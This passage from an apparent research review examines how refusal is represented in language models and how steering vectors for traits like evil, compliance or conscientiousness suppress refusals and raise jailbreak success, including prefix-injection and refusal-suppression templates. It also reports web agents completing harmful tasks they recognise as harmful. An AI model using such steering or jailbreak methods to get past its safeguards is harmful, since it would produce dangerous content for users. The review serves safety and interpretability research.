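Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar gap in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages. They took a harm direction from the prompts and a refusal direction from the difference between outputs that refused and outputs that complied. Averaged over six languages, the cosine between the two directions did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. The harm direction was almost the same in every language, even though models of this kind refuse less reliably in the Indian languages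 than in English. A model can therefore recognize harm fairly evenly across languages but still refuse unevenly.

Adding Sarvam's harm direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had been answering, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones. The refusal direction did so in at most one of five trials. Five trials are very few, but the result suggests that a direction can identify refusals accurately without causing them. It may only reflect the text of a refusal already under way.

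Harm recognition seems to affect refusal through particular components. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the attention heads that carry refusal, then amplified the recognition of harm by a factor of up to 20, and found that refusal did not return.

Models also differ in which internal information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B by copying parts of the activations from one request into a closely matched one, for 42 pairs. Copying progressively more of the model's moral content reproduced up to 66% of the full effect on its moral judgements, but only about a quarter of the effect on refusal. Refusal appeared to depend on a narrow harm signal and little of the other moral content, although the overall difference between the two effects was not statistically clear. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of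 the effect on judgement.

Refusal in Llama seems to draw on much of what the model uses to tell right from wrong, so the case for treating refusal as an expression of character is stronger there than in OLMo. This overlap also makes refusal harder to remove without impairing moral judgement. Removing refusal cut Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions left it at 74.7%. In OLMo, removing refusal cut accuracy only from 75% to 73%. A trait test that disables refusal may therefore disturb moral judgement in one model and leave it nearly intact in another.

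### Training the two signals to move together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions as a weakness to repair. They found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in later layers. They also examined three kinds of successful jailbreak (prompts that get past refusal training). The first lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, the second lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and the third lowered both.

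The second kind is hard to reconcile with reading the refusal direction as the model's decision, since the refusal signal was active and the model answered anyway. Chua and colleagues also measured the harmfulness signal while the model was writing, and it rose again in all three cases, though more weakly in the third. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. However, they built the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful text with benign text, so it may partly track the subject matter.

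Their remedy, HARC, fine-tunes the model so that both signals respond to harmful prompts. At the chosen layers, training minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines of the activations with the two directions, each at its own position, and m is a target value. The penalty disappears only when both cosines reach m. A matching term penalises either signal on harmless prompts, and further terms cover the model's own text and preserve its ordinary behaviour. The average attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase.

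This is sensible for safety, but it makes measurement harder. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the trained layers. A harm direction extracted from such a model therefore includes more refusal, and the cases needed to separate the two, where one occurs without the other, become even rarer.

### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, but it need not be the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones in which every vector controls refusal. A cone is the set of vectors made by combining a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest vectors worked less well as the dimension grew.

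They also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, and removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. This can happen because a network's layers are nonlinear, so a change along one direction can affect another in later layers. A low cosine similarity between harm and refusal, or between a trait and refusal, therefore doesn't guarantee that changing one leaves the other unchanged.

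Wollschläger and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. Several refusal directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusal better than removing the standard direction did. The search used the same target answers for every direction, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

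In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including dangerous requests, questions with missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the response, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

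Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond its abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human. Trait tests often include requests of the last kind, such as questions about what a model wants or enjoys. A researcher could therefore remove the safety direction, believe that refusals were gone, and still get many answers in which the model says that an AI has no wants.

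*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction controlled safety refusals about as well as several did, and different methods found different directions that worked. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in general contexts. Wang and colleagues produced those refusals by instructing the model to decline every question, however innocent. The instruction stays in the prompt and may keep bringing the refusal back, so the result may partly reflect how hard it is to override an instruction.

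These results are more compatible than their titles suggest. One direction can be sufficient for safety refusals even if others would be too. The HarmBench audit also pointed to more than one tendency to refuse.

### What a safety probe reads

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Developers use probes to watch for harmful requests, and researchers use them to infer what a model has recognised. What a probe detects depends on its training labels and on which token's activations it reads. If the labels record whether the model refused or answered each request, the probe is trained to predict that decision, and its correct output is "answered" even when the model recognised harm before answering.

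If steering a model lowers the probe's score, the model may only have stopped refusing, but a researcher could easily report that it no longer recognises harm. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Its internal refusal signal also barely changed, even though the model now accepted the requests, so a probe of the refusal decision may also fail to track whether the model refuses.

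They also used the harmfulness signal as a detector, called Latent Guard. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Checking whether the model recognizes harm has an advantage over checking whether it refuses here, because the model had already failed to refuse these requests.

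Good recognition of harm still does little to predict what the model will do. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a harmfulness probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 94.6% of the time. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous inside the model but still received a harmful answer.

Agents can also recognize a task as harmful when asked, yet still complete it. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. When shown the pages from a task and asked for a verdict, agents that reasoned before answering said to stop in 90–97% of harmful cases and 9–15% of matched harmless ones. Many of them still completed the harmful tasks. Asking them the question just before the final step reduced harmful completions by only 11.5 percentage points, or 5.3 points for agents that didn't reason.

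But the agents may not have recognised the harm when they acted. At that final step, they said to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact was on the current page, but in only 2–14% when it had appeared in an earlier email. Recognition can lapse between reading and acting, so a probe has to be applied to the model when it acts.

It helps to score recognition and refusal separately, as *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) does for models that take images. A refusal is genuine if the response shows awareness of the harm and blind if it doesn't. An answer that shows awareness is labelled informed compliance, and one that doesn't is labelled a deflection. However, the judge sees only the image, the request and the response, and it counts a generic refusal as blind. A terse model may have recognized the harm without mentioning it, and reading its activations could help detect this.

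None of the four outcomes amounts to a wish to harm. Informed compliance comes closest, but the user asked for the harm, and the model may only be following instructions. Recognizing harm is even further from malice, since a content moderator also needs to do it. When *Knowing without Acting* added its recognition vector to an intact model, the model refused instructions and responded to story prompts with dark themes. A judge scoring the model for evil might have counted those stories as an increase in the trait, although the vector came from the model's ability to notice harm.

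The readings may still help to separate harmful compliance from volunteered malice. The harmfulness signal should be high by the end of a harmful request, but when a model answers an innocent question cruelly, the signal should be low at the end of the question and rise only as the model writes. None of these studies tested whether that pattern is a sign of malice, and such a test would need to control for fiction, because a villain in a story the user asked for could produce the same pattern.

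## Building a trait direction and checking how much refusal it contains

A trait direction produced by subtraction can contain a loss of refusal as well as the trait. How much it contains depends on how the researcher builds the sets of "evil" and harmless examples.

### Where refusal gets in

Suppose, as a simplification, that showing the trait adds a vector t to the activations and refusing adds a vector b. Let p be the share of the evil examples that are really refusals, and q the share of the harmless examples that are. If all the other evil examples show the trait, the subtraction gives

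v = (1 − p) t + (p − q) b

If the model never refuses in the evil set but refuses in 60% of the harmless set, v = t − 0.6b, and steering toward evil also steers away from refusal. If it refuses in 50% of the evil set and 10% of the harmless set, v = 0.5t + 0.4b, and steering toward evil makes the model refuse more. Refusal cancels out when p and q are equal, and v contains none of the trait when p reaches 1. Zeng and colleagues were roughly in this last position when gpt-oss-20b would not write any evil examples.

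The value of q depends partly on the questions. It should be close to zero for innocent ones, such as the one about the lost wallet. But the instructions for the harmless set can also cause refusals, for example by telling the model to turn down anything unethical. The simplest check is to count the refusals in both sets before subtracting.

### Three ways to build the contrast

The usual method collects free-form answers under opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. Zeng and colleagues used it on the fine-tuned relative of gpt-oss-20b that supplied their evil vector. Answers averaged 55.59 out of 100 for evil under the evil instructions and 3.79 under the opposite instructions. Zeng and colleagues call this a clean split, but the standard deviation under the evil instructions was 41.02, so some of those answers must have scored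 below 20. The low-scoring answers could be refusals or ordinary harmless advice, and either would weaken the vector.

A second method has a judge filter the answers before the vector is computed. *Persona Matters* (2026), which steers models that write and grade short school answers, keeps an answer only if the judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence. This removes refusals from the evil set, because they score low for evil. But a polite refusal is coherent and not malicious, so it may well stay in the harmless set. Filtering can therefore make the contamination worse. If the model refuses half the time in both sets, the refusals cancel and the unfiltered vector is 0.5t. If the filter removes refusals from the evil set only, the vector becomes t − 0.5b.

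In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told models to play 275 characters and used a judge to label each response as full, partial or no role-play. They dropped the last group, which included refusals. A response counted as full role-play only if the model didn't mention being an AI. They then subtracted the average for full role-play from the average for the model's default responses. They describe no matching filter for the defaults, so the resulting "Assistant Axis" may partly reflect disclaimers about being an AI. For a malice test, it would be safer to drop refusals from both sets, along with the other set's answer to the same question, so that the two sets still cover the same questions.

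The third method uses multiple-choice questions instead of free answers. The model reads each question with the answer letter already filled in, once with the letter for the trait and once with the other letter. The two texts differ only in that letter, so neither contains a refusal. The trait answer has to appear equally often under each letter, or the vector will partly encode the letter. It is also less clear that a direction taken from a single letter captures how the model behaves when it writes at length.

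Refusal can also contaminate directions built with other methods. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compares five steering methods built from interchangeable parts. One part is principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the activations vary most. If the examples differ more in whether the model refuses than in whether it shows the trait, that axis will mostly reflect refusal. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the success of steering and its side effects on other behaviours depended on the combination of method, model and target, so none of these methods seems safe to use without checking.

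A direction can also come from comparing two models. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. They used activations only from the prompts, so the vector could not pick up refusal text. But it includes whatever else the fine-tuning changed, possibly including the tendency to refuse.

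Cao and colleagues' evaluation makes the problem hard to detect. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They measured it as the share of harmful requests that drew a coherent, harmful answer. The unsteered model scored near zero because it refused these requests. Vectors from insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports all raised the share. All four vectors might carry a general misaligned trait, but they would produce the same result if they only reduced refusal.

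### Measuring the overlap with refusal

The usual check is the cosine between the trait direction and the refusal direction:

cos = (v · r̂) / |v|

Here |v| is the length of v, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, as before. A negative cosine means that steering toward the trait pushes the model away from refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 would almost never arise by chance.

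A low cosine with the refusal direction doesn't prove that the examples were free of refusal. Zhong and Li built their "compliant" direction by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to refuse, lecture or withhold. Although this contrast deliberately includes refusal, the direction's cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Perhaps models represent refusing because of an instruction differently from refusing a dangerous request, and the standard refusal direction captures only the second. Steering with the "compliant" direction still removed nearly all of Llama's refusals, despite the small cosine.

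The cosine also depends on which tokens the two directions are computed from, as it did for harm and refusal in gpt-oss-20b. *Persona Matters* computes three versions of each trait vector, one from all the prompt tokens, one from the last prompt token, and one from all the answer tokens. The version from the answer can pick up the wording of refusals, while the version from the last prompt token can only pick up what the model has computed before it starts to write. A researcher who takes the trait direction from the answer and the refusal direction from the prompt may find a low cosine for that reason alone.

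### How well the overlap predicts lost refusals

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether the cosine predicts what steering does to refusals. They used six chat models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. From multiple-choice pairs they built directions for nine behaviours:

- sycophancy
- openness
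- hallucination
- self-awareness
- survival instinct
- preference for short-term reward
- corrigibility, or acceptance of correction
- coordination with other AIs
- opposition to LGBTQ rights

They chose behaviours with no explicit connection to refusal, then gave each steered model the 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They presented the requests both plainly and inside two simple jailbreak templates, prefix injection and refusal suppression. The steering multiplier ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, where negative values steer away from the behaviour.

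Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually under 15 points on plain requests, but inside the templates it often exceeded 30 for some behaviours. Whether steering raised or lowered the rate was hard to predict from a behaviour's name. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally led to more unsafe answers, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights led to fewer.

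The cosine with refusal was a much better predictor. For each behaviour, Li and colleagues measured how steeply attack success rose as they increased the multiplier, and fitted a straight line relating that slope to the cosine. R² is the share of the variation in slope between behaviours that the line accounts for. The last column of the table gives the result of a second experiment, in which they removed the refusal component from each steering vector.

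| Model | R², plain requests | R², prefix injection | R², refusal suppression | Average cut in steering's effect on attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 10.9% |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 24.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 14.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 19.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 19.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 19.1% |

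Under prefix injection, R² was at least 0.85 in five of the models but only 0.02 in Qwen 3B. That exception probably matters little, because steering moved Qwen 3B's attack success by only 1.43 points on average in that condition, leaving hardly any variation to explain. The relationship also reappeared in the other two conditions. Each line was fitted to only nine behaviours, so all the R² values are imprecise.

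Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. Under prefix injection, lowering the cosine by 0.1 was associated with about 4 extra points of attack success per unit of steering in Llama 7B, and about 19 in Qwen 32B. On plain requests, sensitivity showed no clear trend with size, so the conclusion may apply only when the model is also under attack.

The overlap affected harmless requests too. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness direction, which points away from refusal, made the models refuse fewer harmless requests. The direction for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points toward refusal, made them refuse many more. This may be because the offensive answer option triggers the model's recognition of harm, which then becomes part of the direction. An evil direction built from offensive options could have the same problem. Steering with it would then make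 the model refuse more, and a harm score that counts refusals as harmless might fall as the push toward evil grew stronger.

The results come from single runs, and Li and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones. They report that steering left general ability almost unchanged, but in Qwen 7B one direction changed the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 12.3 points. Some of the vectors clearly affected more than the traits they were named for.

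### Removing the refusal component

If a trait direction overlaps with refusal, we can subtract the overlap, using the same formula that removes refusal from activations:

v′ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

For example, let r̂ = (1, 0) and v = (−3, 4). Then v · r̂ = −3, and v′ = (−3, 4) + (3, 0) = (0, 4). The new vector has no component along r̂. Its squared length is 16, compared with 25 for the original, so the projection has removed 9/25, or 36%. The cosine between v and r̂ was −3/5 = −0.6, and its square is also 0.36. This holds in general. By Pythagoras,

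|v|² = (v · r̂)² + |v′|²

and since v · r̂ = |v| cos, the part removed is |v|² cos². The projection always removes a share cos² of the squared length.

At the cosines that Zhong and Li found, the projection would remove only 3% of the squared length in Llama and 8% in Qwen, but a component this small can still have a large effect. Steering shifts the activations along the refusal direction by α|v| times the cosine, and the effect depends on the size of this shift relative to the gap that normally separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If v has length 10, α is 2.5 and the cosine is −0.18, the shift is −4.5. If the gap is 5, a component that makes up 3% of the vector's squared length cancels 90% of the gap.

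Li and colleagues applied the projection only to their steering vectors and left the model's own activations unchanged, so the model could still use its refusal direction. They then averaged the absolute value of the change in attack success over all behaviours and strengths. The projection reduced this average by 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so most of the effect on safety remained. In Qwen 14B under prefix injection, for example, the average fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

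The high R² values mean that the cosine explains most of the differences between behaviours, so it seems surprising that removing the overlap changes so little. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has more than one dimension, and that later layers may rebuild a refusal signal from what remains. The first suggestion would explain both results, because a vector that opposes the standard refusal direction may also tend to oppose other directions involved in refusal. The cosine would then predict the total effect well, even though the projection removes only part of it.

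Some of the remaining effect is probably noise. On plain requests, steering changed attack success by an average of only 1.5 to 4.2 points, or a few answers out of 100, and no projection could remove random changes of that size. But noise can't explain the shifts of 10 to 17 points that remained in the three larger Qwen models under prefix injection. Projection also shortens the vector, which would weaken steering whatever direction was removed. At a cosine of 0.3, it shortens the vector by only about 5%, so this is unlikely to explain a 20% cut in the effect.

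The trait score for v′ is still worth reporting next to the score for v. If the score is much lower with v′, the original rise probably depended on the refusal component, though the projection may also have removed part of the trait if malice and a lack of refusal share a mechanism. If the score stays high, contamination from the refusal component is less likely, but the model may still have lost refusals in another way, so the researcher has to count refusals again when steering with v′.

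### Kind traits that weaken refusal

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, studied the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, the group wrote 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and structure, with one sentence showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level. The model only read the sentences, so the examples contained none of its own refusals. Even so, in Llama-3.1-8B the conscientiousness direction pointed away from the refusal direction, with an average cosine of −0.164.

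They then gave the models about 380 harmful requests. When a system prompt told Llama to be highly conscientious and agreeable, it gave unsafe answers to 3.7% of them, about the same as with a neutral prompt. Steering it toward the same two traits raised the figure to 81.8%, higher than for any other persona they steered with, including one based on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. These answers were coherent and often thorough, and would probably have raised an evil score too.

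To check whether the steering was simply stronger than the prompt, *Persona Non Grata* had a judge rate how strongly the traits showed in answers to everyday questions. Of the five steering strengths tested, the one used in the main experiment matched the prompts most closely. So how a model is given a personality can matter as much as the personality itself, at least in Llama.

The cosine explains only part of the result. *Persona Non Grata* steered toward a low level of a trait by reversing the sign of the vector. If the vector pushes Llama away from refusal with one sign, it should push Llama toward refusal with the other. The table shows the results for Llama, which gave unsafe answers to about 3% of the requests without steering.

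| Trait | Average cosine with refusal | Unsafe answers, steered high | Unsafe answers, steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

A trait vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicts fairly well whether steering toward high or low levels of the trait is more dangerous. For every trait except extraversion, whose cosine is close to zero, steering away from refusal led to more unsafe answers. But steering toward low conscientiousness, which should have made Llama refuse more, still raised unsafe answers from about 3% to 29.5%. Across all ten conditions, an average of about 53% of answers were unsafe. Much of the rise therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction.

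The larger models behaved differently, with steering towards any of the personas giving unsafe answer rates of 9.5% to 11.7% in Gemma-3-27B and 1.5% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5-27B. *Persona Non Grata* takes this as a sign that these models resist this kind of steering. But it used vectors of length 1 in every model and matched the strength of steering to that of prompting only in Llama, so the steering may have been too weak to affect the larger models. Gemma's rate without steering was 10.7%, in the middle of its steered range, as one would expect if the vectors had almost no effect.

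### Why random vectors are a necessary control

If steering in either of two opposite directions makes a model less safe, steering in a random direction might do so too. Cao and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar risk with vectors built for harmless purposes. Vectors meant to make a model more compliant or to format its output as structured data also made its replies less likely to open with a refusal.

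When an evil vector lowers the refusal rate, the drop may have nothing to do with evil. A researcher can check this by steering the same model with several random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and strength. If the evil vector lowers the refusal rate from 80% to 50%, and random vectors lower it to 58% on average, then about 22 points of the 30-point drop can be explained without the trait. The effect of random vectors varies so much between models that results from one model can't serve as a control for another.

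The researcher should make the same comparison for the trait score and the coherence of the answers. If random vectors raise the evil score almost as much as the evil vector does, the score is mostly measuring disruption.

Random vectors may be too weak a control. They are spread over thousands of dimensions, many of which the model may hardly use, whereas a trait vector comes from real activations. A researcher can make a stricter control by shuffling the "evil" and "harmless" labels on the examples, subtracting the averages as usual, and scaling the result to the real vector's length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used both controls in OLMo.

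Neither control detects refusal inside the trait vector. A random vector has a cosine near zero with refusal, so an evil vector that contains a lot of refusal will outperform it even if the rest of the vector has no effect. Researchers can test for this by steering with only the removed refusal component, (v · r̂) r̂, at the original strength. If this raises the trait score about as much as the whole vector does, the score is weak evidence that the vector represents malice.

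### Adding a trait vector during fine-tuning

Researchers also use trait vectors to stop a model from learning a trait. In preventative steering, they add the vector to the activations while they fine-tune the model on examples of the trait. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, fine-tuning doesn't have to change the weights as much to fit the examples. They then remove the vector, and the finished model should show less of the trait. If the vector also pushes the model away from refusal, fine-tuning may also do less to reduce refusal, and the finished model may refuse more than it would have without steering.

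In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination (invented facts) and added a hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without the vector, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 72.3% of HarmBench requests. At the highest strength, this fell to 4.4%. The vector had much less effect on hallucination, its actual target, which still scored 77.3%. The rate of harmful answers also fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B, while the hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above.

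Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector affects refusal more strongly than it affects hallucination. That may be right, but most of the change in safety happened at strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96%, close to its ceiling. The trait could have weakened at those strengths with little change in the score, because a model can become somewhat less prone to invent facts and still do so in nearly every answer.

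The fine-tuning data are a more serious problem. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 72% after training on hallucination examples, but only 20% after training on sycophancy examples. The hallucination data seem to have made the model stop refusing many requests, and the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. The vector could have done this because it contains refusal, or because adding it changed what the model learned in some other way. Tang and colleagues did not report the vector's cosine with refusal, which would have helped somewhat in choosing between these explanations.

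The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and they differed between benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success started and ended at 48%, but compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest, another safety benchmark, rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Repeating the runs with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the change in refusals depends on the vector's direction.

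## When steering lowers refusal without sharing its direction

Zhong and Li built a "compliant" vector that is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction. When steered with it, Llama-3.1-8B refuses almost no harmful requests, while the effect in Qwen2.5-7B is weaker. They take the vector to represent a persona, the character a model presents, and conclude that persona controls whether the model expresses refusal. If they are right, changing the character can lower refusals even when the steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction is close to zero.

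### The compliant vector in two models

Zhong and Li added the vector at layer 20, with strength 3, while the models responded to 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A response counted as a refusal if its first 500 characters contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". It counted as a bypass if it had no such phrase and at least one of two automated judges, StrongREJECT's own scorer and Llama Guard 3, classified it as harmful. Zhong and Li labelled all other responses "degenerate".

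They then tried to restore the refusals by either adding the refusal direction or removing the compliant direction at one layer. The table shows the percentage of responses with each label.

| Condition | Llama: refusal | Llama: bypass | Llama: degenerate | Qwen: refusal | Qwen: bypass | Qwen: degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
| Compliant steering | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
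| Steering, adding refusal at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 66.1 | 10.9 |
| Steering, adding refusal at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 69.6 | 16.9 | 13.4 |
| Steering, adding refusal at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 9.9 | 70.0 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Steering, removing the compliant direction at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Steering, removing it at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 67.1 | 6.4 | 26.5 |
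| Steering, removing it at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
| Steering, removing it at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 33.9 |
| Steering, removing a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |

The steering clearly works, but "degenerate" is a misleading name for the third label. Zhong and Li describe these responses as typically incoherent or off-topic, yet the label also covers coherent answers that avoid the subject and refusals whose wording is not on the list. A quarter of Qwen's responses received the label without any steering, and in a separate check the steered models answered all 50 harmless questions coherently. So the 56.2% of Llama's responses with this label are probably not all incoherent. If all of them were refusals with unlisted wording, the refusal rate would have fallen to 57.8% rather than 1.6%. That is unlikely,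 because the average score that a third judge, GPT-4o, gave for harmful information rose from 0.05 to 0.61 with steering, on a scale from 0 to 3.

### What the layer experiments can show

Zhong and Li argue that the steered model still computes a refusal but fails to express it, because the persona blocks it in the late layers. They point out that adding refusal at a late layer restores many refusals, while adding it at layer 14 does not. They also note that removing the compliant direction restores refusals only around layers 20 to 22.

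Part of this conclusion follows from the experiment's design. The vector is added at layer 20, so it can affect refusal only from that layer on and cannot change what layers 1 to 19 have computed from the prompt. To find out where a persona normally acts, researchers would need to induce it with a prompt or steer from an early layer.

The most striking result, the return to 96.8% at layer 20, also follows almost automatically. Let v̂ be the compliant direction scaled to length 1, and let s be the length of the vector that steering adds. The experiment adds s v̂ to the activations h and then immediately removes everything along v̂:

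(h + s v̂) − ((h + s v̂) · v̂) v̂ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

The steering term s drops out, so the result would be the same at any steering strength, including zero. This condition therefore measures what happens when an unsteered model loses its compliant component at layer 20. That is informative, but it hardly supports the conclusion. If the model's ordinary level of compliance were suppressing refusals, removing it should have increased them. Llama was already refusing nearly everything, so its refusal rate could barely rise. Qwen's rate could have risen, but it fell from 69.0% to 67.1%.

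The failure at layer 18 is just as predictable, since removing a direction there cannot undo an addition two layers later.

Layer 22 is more informative because two further layers have by then processed the added vector and could have passed its effect on in other forms. Removing the compliant direction there still brought Llama's refusals back to 85.9%, so most of the effect had not yet spread beyond that direction. At layer 24, the same removal brought them back only to 49.8%. This suggests that layers 23 and 24 play a large part in turning the added vector into fewer refusals. But Zhong and Li did not try other injection layers, and a vector added at layer 10 might show the same pattern at layers 12 and 14.

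In Qwen, removing the direction at layer 22 raised refusals to 75.7%, above their unsteered level, but bypasses were also more common than without steering (12.8% against 5.1%), so the model did not simply return to its unsteered behavior. Removing the direction at layer 22 without steering would show how much of this comes from the removal itself.

The random control is weak because the added vector has almost no component along a random direction, so removing that direction should change very little whatever the mechanism. Zhong and Li used only one random direction, at one layer, and never steered with a random vector of the same length as the added one.

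The failure of early refusal addition is the main evidence that the block sits downstream. In Llama, Llama Guard classified 98.1% of the responses produced with early addition as unsafe. But their average StrongREJECT score was 0.008 out of 1, below the unsteered model's 0.013, and GPT-4o detected almost no harmful information in them. A response counts as a bypass if any one judge flags it, so the 95.8% bypass rate depends almost entirely on Llama Guard. The model may have agreed to the requests without writing anything useful. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their claim on the removal experiments.

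Adding refusal at late layers has a milder version of the same problem. With refusal added at layers 22 and 24, Llama Guard classified 53.7% of Llama's responses as unsafe, but only 24.6% counted as bypasses. The 29.1% that were unsafe but not bypasses must contain a refusal phrase, so Llama Guard rated nearly half of the "restored" refusals unsafe.

### A small cosine can still cancel refusal

Zhong and Li also argue that the compliant vector cannot work by cancelling the refusal signal, because the cosine between the two was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. This doesn't follow, because a long vector or strong steering can make up for a small cosine. The compliant vector had a length of 4.94 in Llama and 36.72 in Qwen before they rescaled it to match another vector. If the rescaling changed little, steering at a strength of 3 would move the activations against refusal by about 2.7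 units in Llama and 31 in Qwen. We can't tell whether a push this large would cancel refusal, because Zhong and Li do not report the normal gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction.

Zhong and Li could have tested this by removing the vector's refusal component before steering. When Li and colleagues did this for the traits they studied, most of the effect on safety remained, so Zhong and Li may well be right that something other than direct cancellation is involved. It would also help to measure activity along the refusal direction at every layer while steering with the compliant vector, as Wollschläger and colleagues did when they removed directions. If the refusal signal stayed strong through the last layer and the model still answered, that would be good evidence that the vector blocks the expression of refusal, while a signal that faded after layer 20 would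 suggest that the vector had weakened refusal itself.

Even if the mechanism were settled, "persona" would overstate what this vector represents. Its positive examples came from instructions not to refuse and its negative examples from instructions to refuse, so the finding shows little more than that willingness to answer controls refusal. Zhong and Li also built vectors for evil, callous and hostile characters and showed that they changed the tone of ordinary conversation, but the experiment on harmful requests used only the compliant vector. In their conference abstract, they make the more modest claim that "personas can condition refusal", which their results support better.

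*Steering Externalities* shows that a vector for formatting, not just one for a character, can lower refusals. According to the paper, steering makes the model represent a harmful request more like a harmless one. This changes the first few tokens of the response, and the model continues from there.

### Changing whom the model thinks it is talking to

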